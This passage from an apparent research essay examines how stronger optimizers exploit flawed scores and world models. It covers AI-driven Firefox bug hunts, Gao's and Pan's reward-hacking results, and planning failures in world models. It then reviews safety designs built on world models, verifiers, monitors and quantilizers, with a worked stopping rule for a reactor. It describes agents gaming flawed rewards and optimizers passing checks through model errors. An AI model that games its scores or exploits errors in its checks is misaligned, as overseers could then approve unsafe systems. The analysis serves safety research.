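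This fits the second model, in which a stronger search restarts the loop, but it doesn't prove that the old supply is still large. Firefox gains new code with every release, so some of the 81 flaws may be recent. The fall from 180 high-severity bugs to 81 doesn't show that the supply is shrinking either, because the two searches used different models and nobody has published how long each one ran. A fairer test would run the new model on the April version with all its known bugs patched. That would exclude flaws in later code and show how much the earlier search missed.

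One earlier patch held against the stronger search. Firefox's sandbox confines the code that displays web pages. Outside researchers had escaped it several times by altering prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects inherit. Mozilla froze the prototypes by default instead of fixing each case separately. Its engineers later read the AI system's logs and saw many attempts to use this route, all of which had failed.

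When exploits are easy to find, the work shifts to checking reports and fixing the bugs. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) calculates that the campaign behind the first 22 vulnerabilities submitted about five reports for each one accepted. Using assumed prices, it estimates that checking these reports could cost at least as much as generating them. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's fixes. In the Go experiment, by contrast, most of the effort went into finding exploits.

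### More search and worse results

A bug tally counts every flaw equally, but an optimizer picks the behaviour that scores best. Researchers have therefore also measured how the true result changes as an optimizer searches harder to maximize an imperfect score.

In 2022 Leo Gao and colleagues trained small models to imitate a large one that stood in for human judgement, then selected answers by the small models' scores. As selection became stronger, the large model's score rose at first and then fell. When they generated n answers and kept the one the small model scored highest, the gain in the large model's score followed the curve d(α − βd). The constants α and β are fitted to the data, and d measures how far selection shifts the answers from the usual ones, with d² = ln n − 1 + 1/n. The table below uses made-up constants, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

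| Answers to choose from | d | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 148 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

Alexander Pan and colleagues, also in 2022, found that the change can be sudden. They trained agents of different sizes on flawed scores, and in some tasks a more capable agent switched to behaviour that earned a much lower true reward. In a traffic simulator that scored average speed instead of commuting time, larger networks learned to keep cars from merging onto the motorway.

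Similar results have since appeared in planning with learned world models. Chen (2026), in *When More Planning Hurts Learned Planners for World Models*, used PushT, a simulated task in which a round pusher must move a T-shaped block into position and also finish in the right place itself. A small network repeatedly revises a plan, guided by a cost that measures how far the predicted final image is from the goal image.

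Chen ran eight scenes with each of two related world models. In each of the 16 cases, every run began with the same ten commands. The next plan got 4, 8 or 12 updates and every later plan got 8, so the number of updates differed for only one decision. The planner succeeded in nine cases with 4 updates, eight cases with 8, and seven cases with 12. The extra updates turned no failure into a success, and both lost successes came from the same scene.

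| World model | Updates | Predicted cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 19.7 | Success |
| Original | 8 or 12 | 10.3 | Failure |
| Related version | 4 or 8 | 21.7 | Success |
| Related version | 12 | 7.5 | Failure |

In both cases, the planner found a plan that looked much better but did worse. The cause may be the world model's errors, the way the cost compares images, or the later decisions. Chen doesn't claim a general mechanism, and one scene in eight is too few to show how often this happens.

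Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, provide more evidence and a way to tell whether search or scoring caused a failure. Their planner samples hundreds of action sequences, keeps the few with the lowest predicted cost, samples again around those, and repeats. They also had a known solution for each task, so after a failure they could compare its predicted cost with those of the sequences the planner tried. The search was too weak if the known solution had a lower cost than everything the planner tried, and the scoring was wrong if the planner had tried something with an equal or lower cost.

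Weak search caused most of the failures on PushT but none of those on Metaworld, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The search was then made four times larger.

| Task | World model | Successes, usual search | Successes, four times the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT (96 tasks) | DINO-WM | 62 | 70 |
| PushT (96 tasks) | JEPA-WM | 68 | 70 |
| Metaworld (112 tasks) | DINO-WM | 45 | 43 |
| Metaworld (112 tasks) | JEPA-WM | 27 | 34 |

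The larger search lowered the predicted cost on 108 of the 112 Metaworld tasks. Success barely changed with DINO-WM, and the gain with JEPA-WM may be due to chance. The cost itself was sound, since it ranked a success above a failure 94 per cent of the time when Jia and colleagues applied it to the images that the robot actually reached. When they applied it to the world model's predictions, it did so 54 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing.

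The same task can move from one kind of failure to the other. Storing DINO-WM's numbers less precisely, which makes its predictions worse, raised the share of PushT failures due to scoring from 22 per cent to 80 per cent and finally to all of them. Moving the goal twice as far away had a similar effect on half of the failures, which fits the idea that a model's errors limit its safe horizon.

The more plans a search considers, the more it tends to overestimate the one with the best score. Suppose N plans are equally good in reality, and the model's errors about them are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The plan with the best score then looks better than it is by about σ√(2 ln N), which is 3.0σ for 100 plans, 4.3σ for 10,000, and 5.3σ for a million. Statisticians call this overestimate the optimizer's curse. Under these assumptions it grows slowly, by roughly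 one σ for each hundredfold increase in the number of plans.

Exploits often violate the assumption that errors follow a bell curve. A box that teleports into a robot's hand, or a bug that gives a player a million points, is an error hundreds of times larger than the usual ones and may be extremely rare. A planner can search harder for a long time with only slightly inflated scores, until it finds one such error and changes its behaviour completely. Such errors may explain some of the sudden switches that Pan and colleagues observed.

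## Refining a safety world model until no planner can break it

An error in a robot's world model might cause a failed trial. If people use a world model to decide whether an AI system is safe to run, the same kind of error could lead them to approve a system that causes a disaster. One remedy would be to keep patching the model until no planner can find a dangerous plan that the model rates as safe.

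Several researchers want to base AI safety on world models. Their main proposals contain parts of this loop, but none includes refining a model until planners fail to break it.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs with three parts. The world model predicts how an AI system's outputs affect the world. The safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't. For a DNA synthesis service, the world model would relate molecular structures to disease, and the specification would require the service to refuse sequences that could help someone make a pathogen.

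They rank verifiers from 0 to 10. An automated search for failures is at level 4, or level 5 if it can also examine the system's internal workings. Strong guarantees start at level 8, where the developer knows how much the search has left uncovered. Level 9 adds a sound limit on the probability of failure. A planner's failure to find exploits would therefore fall well short of what they ask for. They point out that testers evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

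This scale measures how well someone has checked an AI system against the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest other methods for handling errors in the world model itself. Experts can audit it, and developers can test whether a learned model gives enough weight to established scientific theories. The model can keep learning while the system runs, and a monitor can watch for signs that the model is wrong and hand control to a trustworthy backup.

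### The open agency architecture

David Dalrymple (davidad) had outlined a more specific design in December 2022, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. The design has separate parts for learning a world model, planning in it and acting, and people must understand the world model as well as they understand existing science. *The Open Agency Model* also argues against merging planning, action and auditing into one opaque process.

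This design comes closest to a patching loop. Some of its AI services search for sequences of events that the current model allows but people would find very surprising. Others search for outcomes that satisfy people's stated wishes but that they would strongly disapprove of. Reviewers approve changes to the model, and a version-control system tracks each change.

davidad expected to patch some "potentially exploitable holes" in the science, but guessed that there aren't many. He gave no rule for when the search for surprises should stop. He did contrast formal verification with "debugging whack-a-mole", but he was referring to an AI system's behaviour, which a proof can check against the specification, and not to errors in the world model. Surprise is also an imperfect test for those errors, because a model that shares its reviewers' misconceptions won't surprise them.

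### Safeguarded AI from 2024 to 2026

In March 2024 davidad marked that draft as largely outdated and referred readers to his new programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out the programme's original plan to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that lets another AI act only within agreed limits. By its end, the programme was to demonstrate this in at least one narrow area, such as balancing an electricity grid.

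That plan includes a loop that uses counterexamples to train the controller. When the verifier finds a case where the controller breaks the specification, that case goes into the controller's training data and the world model stays the same. People correct the world model separately, by auditing and editing it, and a monitor compares it with incoming data during operation.

In November 2025 ARIA stopped an £18 million machine-learning project within the programme, shortly before choosing a team. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he now expected general-purpose AI to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. Nora Ammann then took over as director. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, no longer depends on timely international agreement to use gatekeepers. The programme now aims to build open-source tools that AI agents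 can use to write mathematical models and proofs about them. If a proof attempt fails, the tools should return counterexamples for the agents' next attempt. The plan relies on auditing, revision and monitoring to deal with errors in the models.

According to its web page in late November 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme had a budget of £59 million and was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. ARIA had dropped a planned call for projects that control physical systems. The programme's funding page still listed the cybersecurity call as open in early December. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

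The move to cybersecurity makes modelling easier, because a program's code is an exact formal object, like the circuits in model checking. But ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), warns that a specification may be incomplete and that assumptions may fail in use. Projects therefore run in eight-week cycles. A team spends six weeks building and verifying a component, an independent red team attacks it for a week, and in the last week the builders study the results and choose their next target. A project of 10 to 15 months has time for five to eight cycles. The schedule doesn't require the red team to keep attacking a component until no more flaws are found.

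### Why refinement might work

The loop still has practical advantages. A disaster in a simulation harms nobody, and a planner can try millions of plans overnight. Someone has to check whether an alarming or suspiciously good plan depends on an error, but this can take little work. For the humanoid robot that learned to lift a box without gripping it, one real attempt would have been enough to find out.

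Some corrections also cover far more than the case that prompted them. Sims's more accurate method of calculating motion removed the energy gain behind his twitching swimmers, whatever their shape. A world model written in explicit scientific terms, as davidad proposes, should allow many corrections of this kind. If someone corrects its heat transfer formula, the correction applies to every plan that involves heat.

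A limited task also needs only a limited model. Dalrymple wanted the programme's first applications to be in areas where the science is well understood, measurements are available, small differences in starting conditions don't make the outcome unpredictable, and the difficulty comes from the number of components. Dalrymple and colleagues add that a world model can be simpler than a policy that does well in it, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well.

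They also argue that accurate world models must be possible, because AI systems can endanger humanity only if they can reliably carry out complicated plans, which would require such models. This gives some reason for optimism, but a dangerous system only needs to predict the results of its own plan, while a safety model has to be right about every plan it approves, including plans that a planner selected because the model rates them highly.

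### Objections to trusting the refined model

davidad himself used to object that no formal model can prove anything about the real world, "because the map is not the territory". He later came to think that good enough maps are plausible, probably if they describe uncertainty with sets of models. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That helps auditors, but an explicit assumption can still be wrong or missing. As they acknowledge, even a perfect model of physics wouldn't settle whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells.

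The loop stops when a planner fails to find an exploit, but that failure proves little because a stronger planner may succeed. Supporters of formal verification would replace the search with a proof, as in model checking. Dalrymple told ARIA that a proof checker is much harder for an AI system to exploit than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case.

Ammann writes in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that a proof is only as strong as the specification and assumptions behind it. A reader who restated davidad's plan in the comments noted that whatever searches for a policy that satisfies the theorem is "putting adversarial pressure" on it. A strong optimizer may pick a policy that passes only because of an error in the world model.

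davidad's answer is to require the proof to hold in a whole set of models at once, so that for any dangerous policy, at least one model in the set reveals the danger. The reader thought that much of the plan's difficulty lay here. The set has to be wide enough to expose every dangerous policy but narrow enough to leave some useful ones. The reader suggested demonstrating this first in a toy example, and understood davidad to have agreed.

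Some errors appear only after deployment. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that completes a million test miles safely, after which other drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. Searching beforehand would not reveal this problem unless the model allowed for drivers changing their behavior. A monitor and a backup controller can help if the error is detectable before it does harm and the backup can still reach a safe state. The backup is needed because switching off the controller of a moving car would itself be dangerous.

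### Designs that tolerate remaining errors

Other designs are meant to limit the damage from errors in the world model, on the assumption that it will always contain some. Suppose a controller at a chemical plant sets how fast ingredients enter a tank, where they react and give off heat. A faster feed yields more product but also more heat, and the tank overheats if the cooling system can't keep up.

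**Sets of models.** Nobody knows exactly how clogged the cooling pipes are, so the world model includes every cooling power between 70 and 100 per cent of the rated value. The planner has to choose a feed rate that is safe at 70 per cent. If the safe feed rate is proportional to cooling power and the true figure is 90 per cent, the plant gives up 22 per cent of its safe output. The plant is protected as long as cooling never falls below 70 per cent and the model leaves out nothing else that matters.

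Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people's behaviour in the same way, by listing what people might do without assigning probabilities. If a set includes everything physically possible, though, hardly any action will be safe in all cases. For example, the random motion of molecules could in principle heat one corner of the tank. davidad's plan therefore keeps ordinary probabilities for such events and uses worst cases only where probabilities would be guesswork.

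In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published Bayesian bounds on the risk of harm for a system that considers many theories at once. Each theory has a weight that rises or falls with how well the theory predicts the data. If the true theory starts with weight w, the chance that its weight ever falls below δw is at most δ, however much data comes in. The bound holds because the average of 1/weight for the true theory never rises above 1/w.

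Suppose the true theory of the tank starts with a weight of one in ten, and δ is 1 per cent. The controller rejects a plan if any theory with a weight of at least one in 1,000 puts the plan's chance of overheating the tank above one in 10,000. There is then a 99 per cent chance that the true theory's weight never falls below one in 1,000. If it doesn't, no plan the controller accepts has a real risk above one in 10,000.

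However, one far-fetched theory can block a good plan until there is enough evidence against it. The bound also assumes that one of the theories is true, so it fails if none of them is. Calculating the bound exactly is usually impractical. Dalrymple and colleagues expect neural networks to approximate it better with more computation, but a planner could exploit any remaining errors.

Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that a plan proven to meet the specification for n steps in a world model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, where ε is the model's maximum probability of error per step. If ε is one in 10,000 per minute, this lower bound is 99.4 per cent for an hour but only 1.3 per cent for 30 days.

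Approving one hour at a time helps because the controller can measure the tank again between hours, compare the result with the prediction, and shut down if they disagree. Without these checks, the second figure would not improve, because 720 hours in a row at 99.4 per cent each also come to 1.3 per cent. The controller needs a safe way to stop at the end of every hour, and ε has to hold in the conditions the planner chooses. An hourly check could also miss damage that builds up slowly, such as corrosion.

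Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in 2016 to limit how hard the planner optimizes. A quantilizer takes plans from a trusted source, such as human operators, ranks them by predicted score, and picks one at random from the top fraction q. If q is 1 per cent, the quantilizer is at most 100 times as likely as the operators to choose any given plan. If the operators would choose an overheating plan once in a million times, the quantilizer would choose one at most once in 10,000 times.

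This limit holds however wrong the world model is, because the model only affects the ranking. But it also applies to brilliant plans, so the quantilizer will rarely choose one that operators would think of only once in a million times. The operators' plans also have to be safe already, and the risk can multiply over repeated choices. A harmful pair of successive decisions can become 100 × 100, or 10,000, times as likely, so it is safer to choose a whole plan at once than step by step.

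Dalrymple and colleagues instead want to limit optimization by using safety specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by optimizing further.

### A stopping rule for the tank

The plant's engineers could also run the patching loop and state exactly what it would mean for the loop to end. Suppose the tank becomes dangerous at 120 °C and emergency cooling starts at 110 °C. The planner may choose only plans whose predicted temperature stays below 105 °C. A small pilot tank provides the trusted check.

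| Part of the rule | Setting | What reopens the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | One fixed version with full access to the world model | A new version or a different planner |
| Budget | 10 million candidate plans for each hour of operation | A larger budget |
| Tolerance | At most 2 °C hotter than predicted, in at least 99 per cent of hours | A stricter requirement |
| Domain | The usual ingredients, cooling water at 5–20 °C, tank at 60–100 °C when the hour starts | New ingredients or conditions outside these ranges |

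Each round then has three steps:

1. Draw starting conditions at random from those the controller will meet in use. Have the planner make its best plan for each, and run the plans on the pilot tank.
2. If every plan stays within 2 °C of its prediction or runs cooler, stop.
3. Otherwise patch the world model and start a new round with new tests. After ten failed rounds, narrow the domain or redesign the tank.

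The first round needs 368 tests, and each later round needs about 69 more than the one before. This keeps the total chance of accepting a model that misses the 99 per cent target below 5 per cent. At an hour per test, the first round takes about 15 days and the fifth about 27.

Random tests normally reveal little about what an optimizer will find, but these tests are informative because the planner chooses the plan in every one, as it will in the plant. If the owners later switch planners, the engineers need to run at least one more full round.

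During operation, a monitor checks that the tank is still within the domain and less than 2 °C above its predicted temperature. If it isn't, a simple backup controller reduces the feed. The monitor is needed because the pilot tank may differ from the real one, for example in how its pipes age.

Even a successful round leaves a considerable risk. In up to one hour in 100, the tank might run hotter than the tolerance allows, by any amount. Suppose each such hour would end in disaster without the emergency cooling, and the cooling fails one time in 1,000. Without help from the monitor, the chance of a disaster is then at most one in 100,000 per hour, or up to 9 per cent over a year of 8,760 hours. To reduce this to 0.9 per cent, the engineers would have to require 99.9 per cent of hours to be within tolerance. That takes 3,688 tests in the first round alone, or about five months on one pilot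 tank.

Multiplying the two failure rates is standard in safety engineering, and Dalrymple and colleagues also describe it, but it assumes the failures are independent. If the emergency cooling uses the same pipes as the ordinary cooling, a blockage could both make the world model wrong and disable the emergency cooling.
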